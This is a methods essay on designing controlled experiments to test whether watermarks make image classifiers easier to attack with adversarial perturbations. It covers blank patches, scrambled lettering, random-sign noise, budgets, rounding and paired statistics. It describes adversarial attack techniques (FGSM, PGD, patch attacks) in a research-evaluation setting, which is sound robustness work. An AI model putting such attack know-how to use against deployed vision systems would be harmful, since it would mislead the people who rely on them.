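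The blank note may still have done harm that this test could not detect, because each model had only two answers to choose from, the object and the word on the note. If a blank note made a model confuse two breeds of dog, the model would still have chosen "dog" over "taxi". A watermark experiment should let the classifier choose from all its classes.

A blank patch can also cause many errors, which makes the attack's own contribution harder to measure. In its tests of adversarial patches that stop a model from locating a person, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore counts only images in which the model still locates the person correctly behind a plain grey patch. For example, if the grey patch causes failure in 60% of images, and the adversarial patch causes failure in those and another 30%, subtracting the two rates attributes 30 percentage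 points to the adversarial pattern. Counting only the 40% of images in which the model succeeded with the grey patch gives the adversarial pattern a success rate of 75%.

Scrambled lettering can separate reading from a response to edges, which a blank patch can't do because it has none of the lettering's edges. The experimenter cuts the watermark into small tiles and shuffles them within its area. This keeps the same pixel values and many of the same edges but makes the words unreadable. If the scrambled version does as much harm as the original, the model probably isn't reading the words or responding to whole characters.

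However, scrambling creates new edges where the tiles meet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) shuffled patches of whole photographs and controlled for these edges by copying the two-pixel-wide seams from the shuffled picture onto the unshuffled one. The paper acknowledges that this control is imperfect because the copied seams also slightly interrupt the shapes in the picture. Someone testing a watermark could likewise copy the seams from the scrambled version onto the readable one.

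To test whether a word's meaning matters, experimenters can compare a class name with a neutral word of the same length, such as "husky" with "maybe". A stronger test is to overlay "cat" and "dog" separately on pictures of both animals. If meaning matters, each word should make pictures of the animal it names harder to attack and pictures of the other animal easier to attack. Harm from lettering in general should be about the same for both words.

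A logo might happen to cover the one detail that the classifier needs. Testing several positions, chosen in advance, shows whether the effect depends on where the logo is placed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested ten adversarial patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. For a 50-pixel patch on a 224-by-224-pixel picture, that would be 7,744 positions. A watermark experiment needs far fewer, but it should report the average over all the positions tested. Reporting only the worst position would turn the choice of position into an attack, as in Adv-watermark.

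The last control overlay is the same mark, in the same place, at a range of opacities. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) did the equivalent with noise, using one noise pattern at three strengths and changing nothing else. It also checked beforehand that people could still read each image. A null result would have been meaningless if the noise were too weak to matter, as would a positive result if the noise had destroyed the evidence. For watermarks, harm that grows steadily with opacity would fit the mark hiding content or reducing contrast, while harm that appears as soon as the letters become legible and then levels off would better fit the model reading the text.

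The range of overlay opacities should include zero, with that image put through the same software and file format as the marked copies, to check whether the processing itself has an effect. Liu and colleagues ran such a check on an earlier attack that recolours the surface of a bowl. With π0, the robot succeeded in 148 of 160 attempts with the original bowl, 154 with a bowl passed through the recolouring software unchanged, and 151 with the adversarial bowl. The attack did almost nothing, but without the result for the unchanged bowl it would have been hard to tell whether the software had hidden an effect.

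### Control perturbations

A second set of controls keeps the watermark and changes the perturbation. Random-sign noise tests whether any change of the same size would do as much harm. For FGSM, the control moves every pixel value up or down by ε at random. For PGD, whose changes vary in size, the experimenter can keep the size of each change and randomise only its sign, which preserves the perturbation's L∞ and L2 norms.

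In a linear classifier, noise like this should have almost no effect. In the earlier example, an FGSM step of one brightness level moved the score by almost 6. If all the weights were the same size, random signs would typically move it by about 0.015, or 388 times less. If random noise causes many errors on marked pictures but few on unmarked ones, the watermark has left the marked pictures close to the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can change the label.

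A single random pattern could be unusually harmful or harmless, so it is better to use several. Liu and colleagues made three random cloths that matched the adversarial one in typical and maximum colour change, and closely matched it in how much neighbouring pixels differed. With π0, average success was 76% with a plain cloth, 56% with the random cloths and 13% with the adversarial one. Random patterning therefore accounted for nearly a third of the drop in success between the plain and adversarial cloths with π0, and about a seventh with π0.5.

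Random-sign noise looks like fine grain, while a real perturbation may follow edges or form larger patterns. Flipping the real perturbation upside down keeps those patterns but puts them in the wrong places. On a watermarked picture, the flip also moves any changes designed for the logo elsewhere in the image. If the logo's area is rectangular, the experimenter could avoid this by flipping the perturbation separately inside and outside that area.

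Flipped perturbations can also hit the pixel-value limits in different places from the original perturbations. Compressing every image's brightness range before the experiment fixes this but also lowers the contrast.

To test whether the attack uses the watermark, the experimenter computes one perturbation on the unmarked picture and another on the marked picture, then adds each to both pictures. Both perturbations must be added after the watermark, since an overlay added later would weaken them. Yao, Jain and Liu's perturbed faces failed to match only when the watermark was present, which shows how strongly a perturbation can depend on one.

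In a hypothetical experiment, perturbations computed on unmarked pictures fool the classifier on 50% of unmarked pictures and 65% of marked ones. Perturbations computed on marked pictures fool it on 70% of marked ones. Of the 20-point rise, 15 points appear with the perturbation unchanged, so they come from the watermark's effect on the picture. Recomputing the perturbation on the marked picture adds only 5. If the recomputed perturbations fool the classifier on only 20% of unmarked pictures, they seem to depend heavily on the watermark. But a perturbation usually works best on the exact picture it was made for, so the same comparison with a blank patch is needed to show how much any mismatch lowers the success rate.

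An attack can also be restricted to the pixels inside the overlay or to those outside it, by setting the perturbation to zero everywhere else. If excluding the overlay's pixels removes the attacker's advantage, the attack was probably exploiting the overlay. Each restricted attack needs to be compared with an attack on the unmarked image that can change only the same pixels. Fort's sticker-only attacks on CLIP lacked this control, so their frequent failure could be due to the sticker's small size.

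### Controls from research on human perception

Two studies of human vision show that ruling out simple image degradation can take a lot of work. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations computed on neural networks also mislead people. They showed 38 people pictures for about 70 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks at once and could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels, which is enough to notice.

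People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the clean ones. The perturbation may have made the pictures harder to see, so the team also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. They had compressed the brightness range of all the pictures beforehand so that neither version would push pixels to their brightness limits. On two networks that the attack had not used, the normal perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

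The difference was much smaller in people. Elsayed and colleagues report that 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the normal perturbation than with the flipped one on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for the pet and vegetable pairs and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

Their other control deals with degradation more directly. They asked people to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane, after perturbing the picture towards one of them. People chose the attack's target class more than half the time. Poor image quality would make people guess, but it wouldn't push their guesses towards the target class.

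In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (*Nature Communications*, 2023), which shares several authors with the first study, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found a weakness in the flipped control. A perturbation might cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers something unimportant. They repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit and still found error rates of 13.5% with the normal perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They accept that some of the original effect may have come from hidden detail.

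They then ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each experiment left a different explanation open:

- In the first, one version of a cat picture was perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. People might simply have preferred the sharper version.
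- The second compared a perturbation with its mirror image. The two had the same statistics, but the normal version looked more distorted. A further test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.
- The third perturbed the two versions towards different classes, such as cat and truck, and asked about both classes. Neither sharpness nor distortion explains why the preferred version changed with the question, but "which omelette looks more like a cat?" is an odd thing to ask.

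People leaned slightly towards the networks' choice in all three experiments. In the third, with a budget of 2 levels, they made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used. Together, the experiments are stronger evidence than any one alone because no single alternative explanation fits them all.

The experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) are a reason to be cautious about forced choices. Agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and the answers offered. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

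The third experiment's design would suit a watermark test well. An experimenter could attack the same goldfish picture towards "carton" and towards an unrelated class, with and without the Chinese characters. The characters should help the "carton" attack much more if they act as a shortcut to that class, but help both attacks about equally if they only degrade the image.

### When matched noise does as well as the attack

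Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, give an example in which random noise was competitive with an attack. Their simplest attack, which uses no gradients, finds the edges in a picture with a standard filter and darkens them, on the theory that classifiers are most sensitive to edges. They tested it on 5,000 photographs with three ImageNet networks.

For comparison, they darkened each pixel by a random amount and set the strength of this noise in two ways. First, they matched the two methods for image quality and compared how often each changed the label. Then they matched how often each changed the label and compared image quality. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the L2 norm of the change for images of a given size, so equal quality here means equal L2 norm.

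By both comparisons, noise did better than the edge attack on VGG-13, matched it on ResNet-50 and did slightly worse on Inception-V3. The results on the first two networks give little support to the idea that edges are a special weakness, which the success rate alone would have suggested.

Warnecke and Rieck caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the noise changes every pixel while the edge attack changes only a small fraction of them. The noise also differs from the edge attack because it only darkens pixels, so about 64% of its squared L2 norm comes from uniform darkening of the whole image and the rest from random variation. Noise with random signs would have tested more cleanly whether the location of the changes matters.

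They also used the networks' gradients to train small filters to cause errors. At a quality level where the typical change is about 25 brightness levels, the trained filters raised the success rate on VGG-13 to 56%, from 27% with the plain edge attack. Training on more pictures doubled the rate on ResNet-50 and tripled it on Inception-V3. The trained filters probably beat noise on those two networks, since noise had matched the plain edge attack on ResNet-50 and done slightly worse on Inception-V3. On VGG-13, noise had beaten the plain edge attack, so the rise from 27% to 56% overstates the trained filters' lead over noise.

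A watermark experiment should add noise of the same strength as the attack to both watermarked and unwatermarked images. The table lists this control and the others.

| Confound | Sign that it is present | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark causes errors without an attack | Errors rise as much in unattacked pictures as in attacked ones | All four cells, using the same pictures |
| The choice of scale creates the interaction | It appears in labels or probabilities but not in margins | All four cells reported with margins |
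| Software or file format changes the picture | A copy with zero opacity gets different scores from the original | The same processing for every copy |
| The overlay hides content or lowers contrast | A blank patch has the same effect | Blank patch of equal area and opacity |
| The lettering adds edges | Unreadable lettering has the same effect | Scrambled lettering |
| The model reads the word | Attacks towards the class it names become easier | Neutral words of the same length |
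| The overlay covers a crucial detail | The effect disappears when the overlay moves | Several positions chosen in advance |
| The chosen strength is unrepresentative | The effect appears at only one opacity | A range of opacities |
| Any disturbance of that size causes errors | Random or flipped changes do as much harm | Random-sign noise and flipped perturbations |
| The watermark only gives the attack a head start | Perturbations from unmarked pictures work just as well on marked ones | Crossed perturbations |
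| The attack exploits the overlay's own pixels | Its advantage disappears when it can't change them | Attacks confined to or excluded from the same area, with and without the overlay |

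## How should perturbation size and attack success be measured and compared?

Even with good controls, an experimenter has to decide where to start measuring δ, how long to run the attack and which pictures to count. Any of these choices can hide a watermark's real effect or create a false one.

### The starting image

Suppose an overlay brightens a pixel by 0.30 and an attack then brightens it by another 0.15. If no other pixel changes by more, the attacked image is at an L∞ distance of 0.15 from the marked image and 0.45 from the original.

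The distance between the watermarked picture and the attacked one shows how much the attacker had to change the picture they started with, so it is the right measure for whether a watermark makes a picture easier to attack. The distance between the original and the attacked picture shows how much the watermark and the attack together changed the original, which matters to someone who wants the final picture to stay close to it.

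The distance from the original image is a poor measure of how much the attack changed it. If the attack had darkened the pixel by 0.15 instead, that distance would have been only 0.15. Under the L2 norm, the overlay can account for nearly all of the distance. The small logo described at the start had a norm of about 8.7. Adding a perturbation of norm 0.5 orthogonal to the logo gives a total of 8.71, and doubling the perturbation raises the total only to 8.76.

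Measuring the budget from the original, unmarked picture also changes the attack. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, most pictures with a half-opaque logo are outside the limit before the attack begins. The attacker would have to erase most of the logo to get back within the limit, so the test would no longer be about a marked picture.

### Resolution and units

The L2 norm grows with the number of pixels. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 12.2 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 16.2 for one of 299 by 299, while the L∞ norm is 0.031 for both. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore use the same L∞ budget of 4/255 for every ImageNet network in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of hardened networks, regardless of input size. They treat resizing and cropping as part of each network's design and accept that the attacks are not fully comparable.

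Comparing marked and unmarked copies on one network avoids that problem, but the experimenter still has to specify whether δ is the change to the file or to the network's input. Sitawarin and colleagues measure it in the file, before any resizing. In the earlier example of bilinear resizing, changing one input pixel by 0.1 required a change to the file with an L2 norm of 0.2.

Confusing units can cause larger mistakes. Many networks first normalise the picture by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. A budget of 0.031 in pixel units is therefore about 0.14 in normalised units. If a program applies 0.031 after normalising, the real budget is 1.8 brightness levels instead of the intended 8.

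Normalisation also changes the limits on pixel values. With an average of 0.45, black becomes −2 and white about 2.4, so a program that clips normalised values to between 0 and 1 would badly distort the image. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) also points out that an attack on normalised values must convert its result back into a valid image as the last step.

Printing the largest change to any pixel value, along with the lowest and highest values in the attacked pictures, catches many of these errors. In an example in Croce and colleagues' software guide, an attack program prints a largest change of 0.03137, which is 8/255 as it should be, and lowest and highest values of 0 and 1. Both marked and unmarked copies should pass this check.

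Calculating δ from the final image, after clipping, also matters. Adding 0.03 to a pure white pixel has no effect, because clipping returns the pixel to white. If an FGSM attack loses 5% of its changes this way, its L2 norm falls by about 2.5%, although the stated budget is the same.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Attacks usually compute fractional brightness levels, but an ordinary image file stores only whole ones. *DMS* (2024) describes how some programs always round up or cut off the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level. Cutting off the fraction darkens the picture. For example, a pixel at level 100 stays there after an increase of 0.9 but drops to 99 after a decrease of 0.1.

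In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) found that the measured size of their attack's perturbations depended on when they rounded. With 100 steps, the attack fooled an ImageNet network every time, however they rounded. But the average L2 distance was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end, 0.32 when they rounded after each step, and 0.28 when they also adjusted the steps to allow for rounding.

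Carlini and Wagner round the pixel values at the end and, if rounding breaks the attack, repair it by changing one pixel at a time. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

Watermarking can produce fractional pixel values. For example, a half-opaque white logo over a pixel at level 100 gives 177.5, which an ordinary image file can't store. If the experimenter attacks this copy and rounds afterwards, the rounding error from the logo becomes part of the perturbation δ. The original image has no such error because its pixel values are already whole numbers. Rounding the watermarked copy before the attack avoids this.

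Rounding can also hide a real difference. Suppose a picture needs an L∞ perturbation of 0.6 levels without a watermark and 0.3 with one. After rounding, both copies need at least one full level, so the twofold difference disappears. Very small perturbations are often enough to fool ordinary networks, so it makes sense to report distances both before and after rounding.

### Resizing twice

In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected a mistake in RobustBench's test on corrupted ImageNet pictures, which does not involve adversarial attacks. The pictures were already 224 by 224 pixels, but the software enlarged them to 256 by 256 before cropping them back. According to the project's notes, removing this step changed the order of the top two networks.

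The unnecessary step cut about 14 pixels from each edge and enlarged the rest, so it, like the centre crop described earlier, could have removed a small corner logo.

A watermark experiment could make a worse version of this mistake by resizing one copy once and the other twice. A common loading routine shrinks a full-size photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to 224 by 224. If the experimenter saves the marked copy at 224 by 224 and loads it with the same routine, the routine enlarges it to 256 by 256 and crops its edges a second time. Sitawarin and colleagues note that repeating most common operations makes no difference. For example, rounding doesn't change a picture whose pixel levels are already whole numbers. Enlarging and then cropping is an exception.

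Software versions can also slightly affect measured accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that the same network's accuracy on 5,000 pictures changed by up to 0.16 percentage points (8 pictures) with different versions of two standard libraries, and they suspect small differences in resizing. Running both conditions on the same software avoids this problem.

### Making the attack equally strong

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum perturbation. If the attack comes closer to the true minimum on watermarked images than on unmarked ones, the watermark will seem to help the attacker even if it has no effect.

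The number of attack steps can greatly change the measured distance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, increasing the DDN attack from 20 steps to 100 cut the average distance from 1.18 to 0.43, but the same increase made no difference for an iterated version of FGSM.

A fair comparison requires running the attack for the same number of steps on the watermarked and unmarked copies, but that may not be enough. In the text-reading experiment by Chen, Sun and Xu, attacks on watermarked text took 78% fewer steps. If an attack needs 50 steps to finish on watermarked copies and 200 on unmarked ones, stopping both after 50 would exaggerate the watermark's effect.

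*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends doubling the number of attack steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise. A watermark experiment should do this separately for marked and unmarked images, then use the larger of the two step counts for both.

They also recommend starting the search from several random points near the picture, and say at least 10 has worked well. Both copies must get the same number of starting points. If one search has a 20% chance of fooling the classifier on a difficult picture, ten independent searches have an 89% chance of at least one succeeding.

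Another check is to increase the budget until nearly every attack succeeds. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, watermarked or not. The classifier gives all these grey pictures the same label, so it can be right about only one class. If success on watermarked pictures levels off at 90%, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist. The watermark may have made the gradient vanish, as described earlier.

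If an attack that doesn't use gradients often succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading, because the gradient-based attack should normally do better. Croce and colleagues describe a network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running its gradient-free part from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

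Results at a single perturbation budget can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 hardened networks over a range of budgets, and nearly all of them changed rank away from the standard budget. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under the L∞ norm. The order of marked and unmarked pictures could also change with the budget. If a watermark makes fragile pictures easier to attack and robust ones harder, it will help the attacker at small budgets and hinder them at large ones.

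If there is only enough computing time to test one perturbation budget, it should be one at which attack success can still rise or fall. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) chose L∞ budgets at which the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy. A watermark experiment could choose its budget this way on a separate set of unmarked images, then use it for both the watermarked and unmarked test images.

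### Which pictures count

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) leaves out images that were already misclassified before the attack. This is sensible for ordinary images, but adding a watermark changes which images qualify.

In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 pictures, the classifier labels 900 correctly without a watermark and 800 correctly with one. It labels 780 correctly both ways. The attack makes the classifier mislabel 540 of the 900 unmarked pictures (60%) and 520 of the 800 marked ones (65%), so the watermark seems to raise the success rate by 5 percentage points.

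But those percentages describe different sets of pictures. The results for the 780 pictures in both sets are:

| | Flipped when marked | Not flipped when marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped when unmarked | 390 | 50 | 440 |
| Not flipped when unmarked | 113 | 227 | 340 |
| Total | 503 | 277 | 780 |

For these pictures, the success rate is 56.4% (440/780) without the watermark and 64.5% (503/780) with it, a difference of 8.1 percentage points.

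The simpler comparison gives a smaller difference because the watermark removed many fragile pictures from the marked group. The classifier got 120 pictures right only without the watermark. The attack flipped 100 (83%) of these in their unmarked form, which raised the success rate for unmarked pictures from 56.4% to 60%. Only 20 pictures joined the marked group because the classifier got them right with the watermark but not without it, and the attack flipped 17 of them. With other numbers, the bias could go the other way.

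To test whether the 8.1 points could be due to chance, the experimenter can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. The 390 pictures that flipped both ways and the 227 that flipped neither way say nothing about which copy is easier to attack. That leaves 113 that flipped only when marked and 50 that flipped only when unmarked. If the watermark made no difference, each of these 163 pictures would be equally likely to fall in either group, so about 81.5 would be expected in each. McNemar's statistic measures how uneven the split is:

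(113 − 50)² / (113 + 50) = 3,969 / 163 ≈ 24.3

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a million experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4.9 to 11.2 points. If the experimenter treated the groups of 900 and 800 as unrelated samples, the equivalent statistic would be only about 4.5, not far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

The four-cell calculation used for the control conditions seems to contradict this result. If wrong pictures stay wrong, the error rates are 10% with neither alteration, 20% with only the watermark, 64% with only the attack and 72% with both. The interaction is (72 − 20) − (64 − 10) = −2 points, which makes the watermark appear to weaken the attack slightly. This happens because the attack can't flip a picture that is already wrong, and the watermark has already caused errors on many of the pictures that were easiest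 to flip.

Using only the 780 shared pictures leaves out the 120 that the watermark harmed most. The report should therefore give the figure of 120 as well as robust accuracy on all 1,000 pictures, which falls from 36% to 28%.

### Comparing minimum perturbations

A minimum-perturbation attack gives a distance for each copy, which shows more than whether the label changed at one budget. The experimenter can divide the marked copy's distance by the unmarked copy's. Here is an invented example with three pictures, measured in brightness levels:

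| Picture | Unmarked | Marked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Average | 12 | 12 | – |

The watermark halved the perturbation needed for two of the three pictures, although the averages suggest it had no effect. The median ratio of the perturbation needed with the watermark to that needed without it is 0.5. The average ratio can mislead because a halving and a doubling should cancel out, but their ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this.

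With ratios, the comparison can also include images that the watermark alone causes the classifier to get wrong. The marked copy of such an image needs no perturbation, so its distance and the ratio are both zero. These zeros can be included in a median but not in an average of logarithms, because zero has no logarithm.

When an attack fails on one of the two copies, only a limit on the ratio is known, and statisticians call such a value censored. Suppose the attack stops at 64 levels. If it succeeds at 16 on the unmarked copy and fails on the marked one, the ratio is above 4. If the results are reversed, the ratio is below 0.25. Censored ratios can still count towards the median, because a ratio above 4 is higher than a median near 1 whatever its exact value.

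If both attacks fail, the ratio could have any value. The experimenter can calculate the median twice, first treating these ratios as very low and then as very high, to see how much they affect the result. It is better to raise the limit until every attack succeeds.

Averaging the distance over successful attacks only, as Zhang and colleagues do, can make a weak attack look strong. On one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, DDN with 20 steps succeeded on 29% of pictures, with an average distance of 1.68. With 100 steps it succeeded on all of them, but the average rose to 2.38. The shorter attack had the lower average because it succeeded only on the easier pictures. If a watermark made more attacks fail, the average could fall in the same way, and the watermarked pictures would look easier to attack.

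Both Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues summarise an attack by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. For pictures classified correctly before the attack, the area up to a budget of B equals the average minimum perturbation, with every distance above B counted as B. In the three-picture example with B = 20, the area is (2 + 4 + 20)/3 = 8.7 for the unmarked copies and (1 + 2 + 20)/3 = 7.7 for the marked ones. The area can include failed attacks, but it depends on the choice of B.

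The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty in a median ratio by resampling the pictures. They draw 780 pictures at random from the 780 shared ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the median. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the medians gives a 95% confidence interval. Each time a picture is drawn, both of its copies and all the attacks on them must be included.

Testing ten watermark positions on each of 780 pictures gives 7,800 comparisons, but still only 780 independent pictures. If the results at all ten positions were the same, treating the 7,800 comparisons as independent would make the confidence interval about 3.2 times too narrow.

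Repeating an attack with different random seeds does not show how much the result depends on the choice of test images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on an ImageNet network with a robust accuracy of 25.3%, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.01 percentage points. Sampling 5,000 test images gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, roughly 60 times as large.

### Reporting what the classifier outputs

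The experimenter should record the label, the margin and the confidence for each picture, with and without the watermark, before and after the attack.

Researchers should record which wrong class the classifier chose for each error, because a shortcut such as ImageNet's carton watermark can change that class without changing the total error rate. The margins show whether the watermark only moved the image closer to misclassification before the attack or also made the attack itself more damaging.

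Confidence is ambiguous unless researchers specify which class they mean. After a successful attack, the classifier might give the correct class a probability of 5% and the wrong class 90%. A "change in confidence" could then refer to the drop for the correct class or the rise for the wrong one.

A minimum-perturbation attack stops close to the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are nearly equal. The margin is therefore close to zero with or without a watermark, and low confidence in the wrong label does not show that the classifier resisted the attack. Comparing margins or confidence after an attack requires a fixed perturbation budget.

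Comparing confidence between networks is also risky. Croce and colleagues measured the typical gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap was 4% for an ordinary network but averaged 21% for those hardened against L∞ attacks, most of which were underconfident. If a watermark lowers confidence by 20 points on one network and 10 on another, the first network isn't necessarily the more vulnerable. The minimum perturbations on each network, with and without the watermark, give a better comparison.
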